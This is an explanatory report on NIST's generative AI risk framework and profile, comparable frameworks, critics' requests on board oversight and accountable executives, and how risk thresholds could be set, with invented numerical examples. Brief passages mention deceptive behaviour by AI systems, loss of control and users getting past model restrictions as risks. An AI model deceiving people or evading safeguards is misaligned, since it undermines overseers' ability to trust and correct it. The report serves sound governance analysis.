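# Gaps in generative AI risk management frameworks: thresholds, board oversight and executive accountability

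## What do risk management frameworks for generative AI ask an organisation to do?

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio, video or code by imitating the data they were trained on. A risk management framework sets out how an organisation should identify, measure, reduce and oversee risks. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI developers have published such frameworks for generative AI. Some are for the companies that build the models, while others also cover the far larger number of hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidance but does not regulate companies.

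*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. For example, a hospital's language model might omit a patient's allergy from one in 10,000 record summaries, which is unlikely but could kill someone. It might also write a clumsy sentence in every fifth summary, which hardly matters. NIST does not fix a formula for combining probability and magnitude. Many organisations multiply them, but one that fears disasters more than nuisances can give severity extra weight.

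A few more terms recur in all the frameworks:

- **Risk tolerance** is the amount of risk an organisation or society is prepared to bear. NIST adds that the organisation bears it "in order to achieve its objectives".
- **Residual risk** is what remains after the organisation has applied its safeguards.
- **A governance action** is a step that concerns policies, roles, decisions or oversight, as opposed to the testing of a model.
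- **The board** is the group of directors who oversee an organisation without running it from day to day.
- **An executive** is a senior manager who does run it, or runs part of it, and who answers to the chief executive or the board.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as a voluntary framework for AI in general. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a sentence describing a condition that should hold in the organisation.

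Under Govern, the hospital writes its policies, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff and settles who is responsible for what. Under Map, it records what the summarising tool is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, including the likelihood and size of each impact. NIST expects the hospital to know enough at that point to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, the hospital tests the tool in conditions similar to those on the ward, brings in assessors who did not build it, and writes down the risks that it cannot measure. Under Manage, it acts on the results, which may mean adding safeguards, monitoring the tool in use or withdrawing it.

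Govern applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to put it in place first, move on to Map, and then work through the functions repeatedly as the system and its setting change.

All of this is optional, in whole and in part. NIST writes that the actions "do not constitute a checklist", and that some organisations may choose among the categories and subcategories while others apply them all. The companion Playbook, an online collection of suggested steps, is voluntary too. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses the framework whether it has adopted ten subcategories or all 72. This flexibility lets a small clinic and a large AI developer use the same document, but it also means that outsiders learn little from a company's statement that it has adopted the framework.

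### Where NIST places tolerance and responsibility

Map 1.5 introduces risk tolerance and reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Two other subcategories depend on it. Under Govern 1.3, the organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its tolerance. Under Measure 2.6, it demonstrates before deployment that a system is safe and that the residual negative risk does not exceed the tolerance. So the hospital writes down how much risk it will bear before it decides how much effort to spend and tests the tool.

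The other steps depend on the first, setting a risk tolerance, but NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST's reason is that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use, and shifts as systems, policies and norms change. It says organisations should follow any limits already set by law, their sector or their profession. Where none exist, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves. NIST also concedes that, until there is a settled way to specify risk tolerance for AI, a framework like this may in some settings be "not yet readily applicable". That concession applies widely to generative AI, which is so new that few existing limits cover it.

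NIST does draw one line of its own. Where a system presents unacceptable negative risk, development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risk. But NIST attaches no probability or quantity of harm to these words, so an organisation still has to judge for itself when it has reached the line. (How one might put a number there is a subject of its own.)

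Map 1.5 doesn't specify who sets risk tolerances, only that they "are determined". It also belongs to Map, the function concerned with the context of a particular system, rather than to Govern. NIST gives a partial answer in its introduction to Govern, which distinguishes between governing authorities, senior leadership and management. Governing authorities, which in a company would mean the board, "can determine" the broad policies behind the organisation's risk tolerance, mission and culture. Senior leaders set the tone, and management aligns the technical work with policy. However, "can" is weak wording for such an important task, and none of the 19 subcategories under Govern mentions a board or a governing authority.

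Two subcategories deal with responsibility. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication that are clear to people throughout the organisation. Govern 2.3 makes "executive leadership", which is a group, responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The hospital meets Govern 2.3 if its medical director signs for the summarising tool. It arguably meets it equally well if the executive committee's minutes record that the committee is jointly responsible, although only the first arrangement would identify one responsible person after an accident. NIST notes that accountability mechanisms and incentives have to come from commitment at senior levels, and that using the framework alone will not produce them.

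### The Generative AI Profile

Version 1.0 appeared only weeks after ChatGPT, and NIST did not write it mainly for generative models. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a companion resource for them. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and replaced it on 26 July with the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but the profile remained in place.

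A profile, in NIST's vocabulary, applies the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. This one begins with twelve risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse:

- **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- **Confabulation:** false content that a model presents with confidence.
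- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** this includes recommendations to self-harm or break the law.
- **Data privacy:** leaks and unauthorised use of personal information.
- **Environmental impacts:** the effects of the computing power that models consume.
- **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that become too much alike.
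- **Human-AI configuration:** over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or undue aversion to it.
- **Information integrity:** content that blurs fact and fiction, up to large disinformation campaigns.
- **Information security:** easier hacking, and new ways to attack the AI systems themselves.
- **Intellectual property:** unauthorised copying and the exposure of trade secrets.
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** for example synthetic child sexual abuse material.
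- **Value chain and component integration:** third-party data and components that users cannot trace, or that nobody vetted properly.

The list dates from mid-2024 and covers only risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out "speculative risks" that more advanced systems might bring. On biological weapons, NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal assistance beyond what a search engine provides, and it recommended continued monitoring. The suggested actions are narrower still. NIST says they primarily address governance, content provenance (establishing where a piece of content came from), testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, which were the focus of the public working group that informed them.

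NIST lists just over 200 suggested actions in tables under the subcategories of the original framework. Each action has a code, a sentence or two of text, and tags showing which of the twelve risks it bears on. For example, GV-1.3-002 is the action that comes closest to addressing how much risk is too much. "GV" stands for Govern, "1.3" for the subcategory on matching effort to risk tolerance, and "002" for the second suggested action under it. Its tags are CBRN information or capabilities; confabulation; and dangerous, violent or hateful content.

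Under *GV-1.3-002*, as reprinted on the compliance site myctrl.tools, an organisation should "establish minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria" and review them as part of its "go/no-go" procedure for approving deployment. The procedure and its thresholds should reflect measurements of the model's capabilities and risks. This is a governance action because it concerns how the organisation reaches a decision. The tests that produce the measurements belong under Measure.

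Suppose the hospital follows GV-1.3-002. It decides that the tool must retain the allergy in at least 99.9% of summaries for patients who have one, runs the test, and has a committee check the result before launch. If the tool scores 99.5%, the committee rejects it. The procedure is clear and an auditor could verify it. But if the hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year, 20,000 of them for patients with allergies, a tool that just passes will omit the allergy from about 20 summaries a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often doctors rely on the summary alone, how severe the reactions would be, and how many allergies staff missed before. A minimum performance score does not set a limit on harm, and the hospital can comply with GV-1.3-002 without ever setting one.

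The action also does not specify who sits on the committee, who may overrule it or what happens to a system already in use that falls below the threshold. Beneath each table, NIST names the group of people whose tasks the actions concern. For Govern 1.3 this is "Governance and Oversight", which, according to an appendix to the 2023 framework, includes management, senior leadership and the board of directors. The board is therefore in the same group as the managers it is supposed to oversee. Critics of the profile have concentrated on the missing limits, the board's undefined role and the absence of a single accountable executive.

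### ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's framework

Unlike NIST's framework, which consists of suggestions, ISO/IEC 42001 consists largely of requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in December 2023. It covers all kinds of AI and describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs some part of its affairs. "Top management", the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and review the system at planned intervals. The organisation must also conduct internal audits and set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Designated managers must approve both the plan for treating the risks and the acceptance of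 any remaining risk. This is firmer than Map 1.5 because specific people must accept the remaining risk, but the organisation still chooses how much risk is acceptable. An auditor checks that the criteria exist and that the organisation applies them, so lenient criteria can pass. Certification applies to the management system and does not show that any particular model is safe.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* is voluntary guidance published in May 2024 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the agency set up. The first of its nine dimensions is accountability, which deals mainly with how to divide responsibility between the developer of a model, the company that builds an application on it, and the cloud provider that hosts it. Each should carry responsibility in proportion to the control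 it has, much as cloud providers and their customers already divide responsibility for security. For harms that this division does not cover, the framework suggests indemnities, insurance and updated liability law. This helps the hospital in a way that NIST's text does not, because much of what could go wrong with its summaries would come from a model that it did not build and cannot inspect. The framework says less about roles inside a single organisation, which Singapore had covered in a 2019 framework for AI in general.

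### Where NIST's revision stands

NIST is now replacing version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Govern 3, which concerns workforce diversity, is an obvious candidate for deletion. None of the three subjects concerns risk tolerance, boards or executives. In the summer of 2026, NIST still stated on its web pages only that a revision was in progress.

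On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which "SI" stands for super intelligence. An executive order of September 2026 had told federal departments and agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new name does not mean that NIST has narrowed its subject to machines that surpass human abilities. The draft keeps the four functions and their names. Until NIST issues a final version 2.0, the framework of January 2023 and the profile of July 2024 remain its latest finished texts on the subject.

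## Which omissions did critics find in NIST's generative AI profile, and did the final text repair them?

NIST accepted comments on the draft profile from 29 April to 2 June 2024. Six researchers affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation in Oxford, submitted theirs in May in a personal capacity. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett et al., 2024) calls the draft a commendable first step and proposes changes to its list of risks and to all four groups of actions. Its governance proposals come largely from ordinary corporate risk management, and the six describe many of the measures as accepted and effective in other industries. One of the six, Malcolm Murray, had been chief of research for risk and audit at Gartner, a technology research company.

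The critics had large developers in mind. NIST's draft used "generative AI" mostly to mean dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A hospital that uses a summarising tool doesn't train such a model, so several of the critics' requests would make little sense for it.

### The eleven governance requests

The comment's table on the Govern function lists eleven things that the actions should include and shows how far the draft already included each one.

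Two entries concern thresholds. Murray and colleagues define a capability threshold as a level of model ability at which the developer would pause development and deployment, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A risk threshold separates acceptable levels of risk from unacceptable ones, and from those that are acceptable only under certain conditions. They found both in a single action, GV-4.3-003, which concerned "minimum thresholds for performance" in decisions about deployment, and asked NIST to make them more prominent. This was a generous reading, since a minimum performance score limits neither dangerous abilities nor harm. They could reasonably have complained that the draft contained neither kind of threshold.

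They said three measures were missing altogether. The first was an overall policy for catastrophic risks, committing the developer to evaluate its models, pause when its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities, and verify that it followed the policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies, and another 13 companies had recently promised to write them. The second was a board committee to oversee generative AI risks and meet at least quarterly. The third was a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for all risk management, including risks to society, but not for product development.

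NIST's draft also assumed that organisations already had a central risk function and internal audits. One action was to connect new policies to the organisation's risk functions, and another was to increase the frequency of internal audits. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to call on organisations without a central risk function or internal audit to create them.

The other four entries were external assurance, whistleblower protection, risk culture and crisis management. The critics found each in the draft, but only in a narrower context. For example, the draft mentioned external audits as one form of public feedback exercise, whereas the critics wanted outsiders to examine a company's whole risk management process.

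They also overlooked some of the draft. In GV-3.2-006, NIST suggested policies to "empower accountable executives" to oversee the adoption, use and decommissioning of generative AI. GV-4.1-005 mentioned the three lines of defence, a model in which the people who build and run a product manage its risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks the work of both. GV-4.3-006 aimed to make risk functions more independent, for example through separate reporting chains. The draft also had several actions on responding to incidents, including rehearsals for failures of third-party systems, although the authors found crises mentioned only in connection with content provenance. Their main claims are still strictly correct, since empowering accountable executives is not the same as appointing a chief risk officer, but the draft was closer to what they wanted than it appears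 in their table.

The table is better evidence of what the draft lacked than of what the missing measures would achieve. Its only source for the chief risk officer is an earlier paper by Schuett, one of the six. For the board committee, it cites the same paper and OpenAI's announcement that it had set up such a committee.

### What NIST added

NIST cut the text heavily before publishing the final version in July, reducing the actions in the Govern tables from 122 to 58. In the draft, NIST had marked 11 of the 14 Govern subcategories it covered as "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat their actions as a minimum. Murray and colleagues objected that this approach produced several hundred foundational actions across the whole document, and they asked NIST to mark whether each action was core. NIST dropped the foundational marks without replacing them, so readers of the final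 version have fewer actions to get through but no indication of which matter most.

NIST cut so much that the removal of an action doesn't show that it considered the idea and rejected it. NIST also thanks the community for many comments without saying which changes came from whom, so we can't assume that a new action came from this comment.

The table below compares the Govern tables in the two versions.

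| Request | Draft, April 2024 | Final, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and risk thresholds | Minimum thresholds for performance (GV-4.3-003) | Minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria (GV-1.3-002) |
| Policy for catastrophic risks | None | No single policy, but a test plan (GV-1.3-003) and a plan to halt (GV-1.3-007) |
| Board risk committee | None | None |
| Chief risk officer | None, but "accountable executives" (GV-3.2-006) | None |
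| Central risk function | Links to existing risk functions (GV-1.2-001), three lines of defence (GV-4.1-005), independence (GV-4.3-006) | None |
| Internal audit | More frequent audits (GV-1.3-003), generative AI in existing audit policies (GV-4.1-006) | None |
| External assurance | Independent audits or assessments (GV-3.2-001), external audits as public feedback (GV-4.1-003) | Independent evaluations or assessments of models and systems (GV-3.2-001) |
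| Whistleblower protection | Generative AI in existing whistleblower policies (GV-4.1-006) | Mechanisms to protect whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005) |
| Risk culture | New look at risk tolerances where safety culture is immature (GV-1.3-005) | Much the same (GV-1.3-006) |
| Crisis management | Reviews after incidents (GV-1.5-004), rehearsed plans for third-party failures (GV-6.2-008) | Much the same (GV-1.5-002, GV-6.2-003) |

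NIST did roughly what the critics had asked on thresholds by moving the action from a subcategory on testing and information sharing to Govern 1.3, which covers risk tolerance. But it barely changed the wording. The only substantive addition was "or assurance criteria", which allows a developer to include a limit on dangerous capabilities or expected harm but does not call for one.

The more important changes are in the actions around that one. Under GV-1.3-003, an organisation writes a test plan and a response policy before it develops highly capable models, and uses them to check periodically for dangerous capabilities in CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Under GV-1.3-006, it reconsiders its risk tolerances to account for unacceptable negative risk, including cases where "large-scale risks could occur". The corresponding action in the draft did not mention unacceptable risk. Under GV-1.3-007,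 the organisation makes a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses such a risk. NIST also added GV-1.2-002, on policies for evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards before and after deployment.

These actions contain much of the catastrophic risk policy that Murray and colleagues wanted, including model evaluations and the means of stopping. But the Govern tables contain nothing on verifying that a company follows its own policy, and the condition for stopping is weaker. Murray and colleagues wanted a developer to pause when its safeguards were inadequate for what the model could do, which evaluators can at least investigate. Under GV-1.3-007, the developer stops when the risk is unacceptable, and NIST lets the developer decide what is unacceptable.

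Suppose a company's tests show that its new model helps amateur chemists much more than expected. The company has followed GV-1.3-007 and has a plan to halt. The head of product thinks the planned safeguards will be enough, but the head of safety disagrees. The Govern tables don't specify which of them decides whether the risk is unacceptable, or who could overrule that person. So the plan depends on the other two things critics found missing, an executive responsible for the decision and a board that oversees it.

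The Manage tables help a little with systems already in use. Under MG-2.4-004, an organisation uses its risk tolerance to set criteria for deactivating a system. Under MG-2.4-002, staff escalate incidents that meet such criteria to "the organizational risk management authority". NIST comes closest to naming a decision-maker here, but it does not say who or what this authority is, or suggest creating one.

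NIST's clearest repair was to whistleblower protection. The draft suggested only adding generative AI to existing policies, including those on whistleblowing. Murray and colleagues replied that the technology might need policies of its own. In GV-2.1-005, NIST now suggests mechanisms to protect people who report a reasonable belief that the organisation is breaking the law or poses a danger to public safety. The danger must be "specific and empirically well-substantiated", unless harm has already occurred. An employee who complains that the company never ran the relevant test could find that standard difficult to meet.

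NIST also met some requests outside the governance list. Murray and colleagues had found no mention of staged release, in which a developer gives access to a few users first and widens it gradually. In MG-1.3-001, NIST suggests considering staged release, and the same page links to a 2023 paper by Solaiman that they had recommended on the subject. The link is the closest thing to visible evidence that their comment had an effect, though others may have recommended the same paper. Murray and colleagues had also asked for models of how particular risks could lead to harm, and NIST added an action on threat modelling, GV-3.2-005.

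The final profile did not add any of the six risks that Murray and colleagues proposed: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence, which could explain why it left out loss of control but hardly why it left out accidents. NIST also removed deceptive behaviour by AI systems from the definition of human-AI configuration, a risk already listed in the draft. Murray and colleagues had objected that this category combined problems with quite different remedies, such as deceptive capabilities and people's aversion to automation. The final definition kept the aversion, but NIST did not list deception as a separate risk. An organisation that builds its catastrophic risk policy from the twelve listed risks could therefore leave out deception, one of the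 dangers that Murray and colleagues most wanted such policies to cover.

### What NIST removed

On executive responsibility, the final text is further from the request than the draft was. NIST removed both the action on accountable executives and GV-1.2-004, which concerned policies for individual and organisational accountability. It also removed the draft's references to system owners. The draft had listed "business or model owners" among the details to consider recording for every system in an organisation's inventory, and two actions under Map 1.1 had called for documenting who owned a system.

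A draft-style inventory entry for the hospital's summarising tool would have shown who owned it, for example the medical director. Under the final GV-1.6-003, the entry may still list roles in human oversight, but those could belong to the nurses who check the summaries. Murray and colleagues describe a risk owner as the individual ultimately accountable for ensuring that a risk is managed appropriately. They had asked NIST to reduce the overlap between the twelve risks partly so that organisations could assign each one to a single person. NIST did move hate speech from the category on bias to the one on dangerous and violent content, much as they proposed. This made the risks easier to assign, but NIST also removed most of the text about assigning them.

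Both versions include "senior leadership" as one example in a list of oversight functions. The draft listed senior leadership, legal, compliance and risk, and in the final action, GV-4.1-003, NIST replaced "risk" with "internal evaluation". NIST addressed the table containing that action to people who design, develop, deploy and operate AI, and did not label it for governance and oversight.

NIST made similar changes to audits. The final text replaces independent audits with independent evaluations, and audit clauses in supplier contracts with clauses that let the organisation evaluate a supplier's processes. It also drops every reference to internal audit from the Govern tables. This matters because audits and evaluations check different things. An evaluation of the summarising tool measures how often it omits an allergy, while an internal audit checks whether the approval committee saw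 that result before launch and followed its own rules. Internal auditors also report to the board, so managers cannot hide the findings from it. An appendix to the profile still lists "auditing and assessment" among 25 governance tools that organisations can carry over from other kinds of AI, but it does not explain how to set up an audit function or who that function should report to.

Neither version of the Govern tables mentions a board. The final Manage tables do so once, in MG-3.2-007, where NIST suggests using feedback from "organizational boards or committees" when deploying applications built on other companies' models. That phrase could include the board of directors, but also an ethics review board or a committee of middle managers. NIST also suggests only that organizations use feedback from such a body, not that directors oversee risk.

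### How much the wider framework supplies

NIST has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. In the final profile, it writes that the actions in its 2023 framework and the Playbook already apply to generative AI. The profile adds to those actions. NIST says it left out some subcategories because it focused on the topics of its public working group, and that it may cover them later. NIST may therefore have advice on an action even if the profile omits it.

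This answer is strongest on executive responsibility, because the subcategory that covers it, Govern 2.3 in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, applies to chatbots as much as to any other system. The profile has no action under Govern 2.3, but the draft had none either, so NIST deleted nothing there. Three other Govern subcategories, on staff training, diverse teams and the use of feedback, have no actions in the profile for the same reason.

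The Playbook goes further than the framework. Under Govern 2.3, NIST suggests that organisations can set up board committees to oversee AI risk, and it notes that some give a designated officer authority and resources for their AI systems. Critics can fairly say that NIST put the committee suggestion in general AI guidance and did not repeat or develop it for generative models, so a company that works only from the profile will not come across it.

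The profile also gives boards a nominal role through the label "Governance and Oversight", which covers both boards and managers. NIST attaches the label to 9 of the profile's 15 Govern tables, including those on risk tolerance and on roles and responsibilities. But a company could leave every action in those tables to its managers and still be consistent with the label.

The wider framework helps least with thresholds. Map 1.5, the subcategory on determining risk tolerances, has no actions in the profile either. In several of the profile's actions, NIST refers to risk tolerances as if organisations already had them. One involves comparing a system's outputs with its "pre-defined" tolerance, and another involves retiring models that perform outside defined limits. Murray and colleagues wrote that many developers of generative AI had not established any tolerance levels, so those developers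 have no limits to apply in such actions.

### Small organisations and immature ones

Another defence of the profile is that it has to suit organisations of every size. NIST intended its framework to be voluntary and resource-efficient. A clinic with twelve staff cannot sensibly appoint a chief risk officer and create an internal audit function because it has started to use a chatbot. This defence became stronger in the final text, where NIST uses "generative AI" to mean generative foundation models in general, no longer mainly the very large dual-use ones. The comment's requests would now apply to a wider range of organisations than it was written for.

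It is still not a good reason for leaving the requests out. NIST states that some actions suit developers but not deployers, and leaves each organisation to work out which ones apply to it. Several clearly don't apply to the clinic. Under GV-2.1-004, for example, organisations involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks. NIST could also have added a board committee only for companies that develop highly capable models, and it would not have applied to the clinic.

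Murray and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They wrote that AI risk management was young and that many developers lacked internal audit and risk tolerances, though they gave no figures. They proposed that NIST arrange the actions in each subcategory by the developer's maturity. A start-up might begin by writing down its risk tolerance and naming the founder accountable for its model. A company with thousands of employees would also have a central risk function, internal audit and a board committee. NIST did not adopt the proposal, and the final profile has no maturity levels.

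Grading by maturity has a weakness that the comment does not discuss. A laboratory of fifty people with immature risk management could train a dangerous model, yet a scheme based only on maturity would give it the lightest expectations when it needed stricter ones. Grading by the model's capabilities would avoid this. NIST already does so in GV-1.3-003, which applies its test plan to highly capable models whatever the company's size, but it did not extend the same condition to the board, the responsible executive or internal audit.

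## What is a risk threshold, and how could one be set?

A developer can follow NIST's profile and prepare a plan to halt a dangerous model without having agreed at what point to use the plan. To set that point in advance, the developer has to settle four things that documents on AI risk often confuse with one another. The examples in the table are invented and concern a company worried that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

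| Term | What it describes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | How much risk people are prepared to bear | "We accept only a very small chance of contributing to a mass poisoning" |
| Risk threshold | A stated limit on likelihood and severity | The model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 100 people |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | The model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent |
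| Required strength of safeguards | How well the protections must work | Filters and other protections remove at least 75% of the added risk |

Developers can test a model's capabilities directly, so capability thresholds are much easier to apply than risk thresholds. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. (Schuett was also one of the six critics of NIST's draft.) The computing power used in training is an even cruder proxy. The EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that need closer scrutiny, starting at 10^25 operations, and Koessler and colleagues would keep it for that kind of initial filter.

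The terms for thresholds cause confusion. In 2023, OpenAI called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although they specified neither the likelihood nor the severity of harm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The text let companies define these thresholds by model capabilities, although its wording suggests risk thresholds. A company could therefore keep its promise without ever stating how likely a disaster would have to be before it stopped. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so.

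### How aviation and nuclear regulators state their limits

Regulators in older industries set numerical limits on how likely failures can be. Guidance issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1988, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows no more than one failure per billion flight-hours that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. One aircraft flying non-stop would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

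The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation considers a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find the rule vague and say it stifles innovation. In a similar scheme for AI, the intolerable-risk threshold would be the upper limit, and the expense of further safeguards would not excuse exceeding it.

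A numerical risk threshold means little until the regulator specifies what it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators then replaced these limits with a single one of 1 in 10,000 for all three dangers combined, about the same total. An AI developer that sets separate limits for chemical, biological and cyber attacks also has to add them up, or the total risk it allows can grow with each new category.

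A risk threshold also depends on the area and period it covers. For nuclear plants, US regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile and to the population within 50 miles. A chatbot used all over the world has no comparable boundary. A period of 12 months would suit a company's business cycle, but someone using a model to develop a biological weapon might take several years, and the harm would then fall outside that period.

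Regulators' risk limits look more rigorous than the methods behind them. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators study the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copy other industries, or weigh costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries. Many use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual, but they disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under a UK limit for transporting dangerous substances. The equivalent Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

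Shipping regulators are an exception because they did weigh harms against benefits. They took aviation as their model of an acceptable industry and calculated its benefit per death, using company revenue to measure the benefit. This method would work badly for AI. If a model helps cure a disease, its developer's revenue may reflect very little of the benefit, and the same model might also help someone spread a disease.

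### From a limit to a required safeguard

A risk threshold doesn't tell engineers what to build. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a way to get from one to the other. Most of them worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit, and one was Malcolm Murray, another of the six critics of NIST's draft. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm over a period. (In the terms used here, this is a risk threshold.)
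2. It models how the harm would occur, breaking each scenario into steps such as finding a weakness in a company's software, and asks experts to estimate the probability of each step.
3. It chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign that the risk is rising, and marks the level at which action becomes necessary. Usually this is a score on a test of the model's abilities.
4. It pairs that level with a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, and states the minimum that would keep the risk within the tolerance.
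5. If the model reaches the marked level, the safeguards must meet their minimum. If they can't, development stops until they can.

Setting any two of the tolerance, the risk level and the control level determines the third. In theory, a developer could train a much more capable model and build much better safeguards. But Campos and colleagues think that in practice few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, which leaves the model's abilities as the main thing a developer can adjust.

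Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The security level refers to how hard the model would be to steal. The example shows the form of such a rule well, but the safeguard is incomplete because protection against theft doesn't stop a paying customer from using the model to attack a bank. Elsewhere they ask for a separate indicator for this kind of misuse, such as how many times a month users get past the model's restrictions.

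The example also shows that a limit can be written in different ways. Campos and colleagues say that developers should eventually express risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. A 1% annual chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $5 million a year. So is a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of $50 billion in damage, which most people would regard as a very different risk. A developer that limits only the expected loss treats the two as equal. Regulators more often set a maximum probability for each size of accident, with lower maximums for larger accidents, and an AI developer could do the same.

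For harms that are hard to price, Campos and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the probability of a specific scenario. Their example is a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At that rate, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 65%. They offer the figure only to show the format, but few people outside the company would accept such a limit, which is why limits should be public.

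Developers can do most of this work before the final training run. They can roughly forecast a model's abilities from the computing power and data they plan to use. Strong security takes a long time to build, and once a model is ready to sell, managers are under pressure to decide that the safeguards are good enough.

The second step is the weakest part of the method. Campos and colleagues concede that researchers still lack a detailed understanding of how AI causes harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk below the tolerance.

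### An invented example with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year each attempt a certain kind of attack, and each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The annual risk is then about 1 in 10,000. If a new model multiplies that chance by 5 for every group, the annual risk rises to about 5 in 10,000, an increase of about 4 in 10,000.

Under the developer's risk threshold, the model may add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. Without safeguards it would add 4 in 10,000, so the safeguards must remove 75% of the added risk. If the model instead multiplies the chance by 50, it adds about 49 in 10,000, and the safeguards must remove 98% of that.

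More generally, let *n* be the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that each succeeds without the model, *m* the multiplier and *L* the limit. The added risk is roughly *n* × *p* × (*m* − 1), and the share of it that safeguards must remove is 1 − *L* ÷ (added risk). If the added risk is below the limit, the developer needs no safeguards to meet the limit. The table keeps the limit at 1 in 10,000 and the number of attempts at ten.

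| Chance per attempt without the model | Multiplier | Added annual risk | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 4 in 10,000 | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 49 in 10,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 0.4 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 40 in 10,000 | 97.5% |

Nobody knows, to within a factor of ten, the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attack has hardly ever happened. An estimate ten times lower would mean the developer needs no safeguards, while one ten times higher would mean it needs nearly perfect ones.

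A best guess is also a poor basis for planning. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that the multiplier is 5 and a 10% chance that it is 50. The expected added risk is then 8.5 in 10,000, more than twice the figure for a multiplier of 5, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely case. Safeguards must remove 88% of this risk to meet the limit. If the developer plans only for a multiplier of 5 and builds safeguards that remove 75%, but the multiplier turns out to be 50, the remaining risk is about twelve times the limit.

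If every attempt is equally dangerous, safeguards that remove 75% of the risk can fail one time in four, while those that remove 98% can fail only one time in 50. A 98% reduction is also harder to prove. If testers imitate attackers and the safeguards stop every attempt, 11 attempts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the safeguards stop at least 75%, but showing 98% takes 149. Either result holds only if real attackers are no more skilful than the testers.

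The simple formula leaves out the possibility that a model encourages more people to try. If the number of attempts doubled to 20 while the multiplier stayed at 5, the model would add 9 in 10,000, and the safeguards would have to remove 89%.

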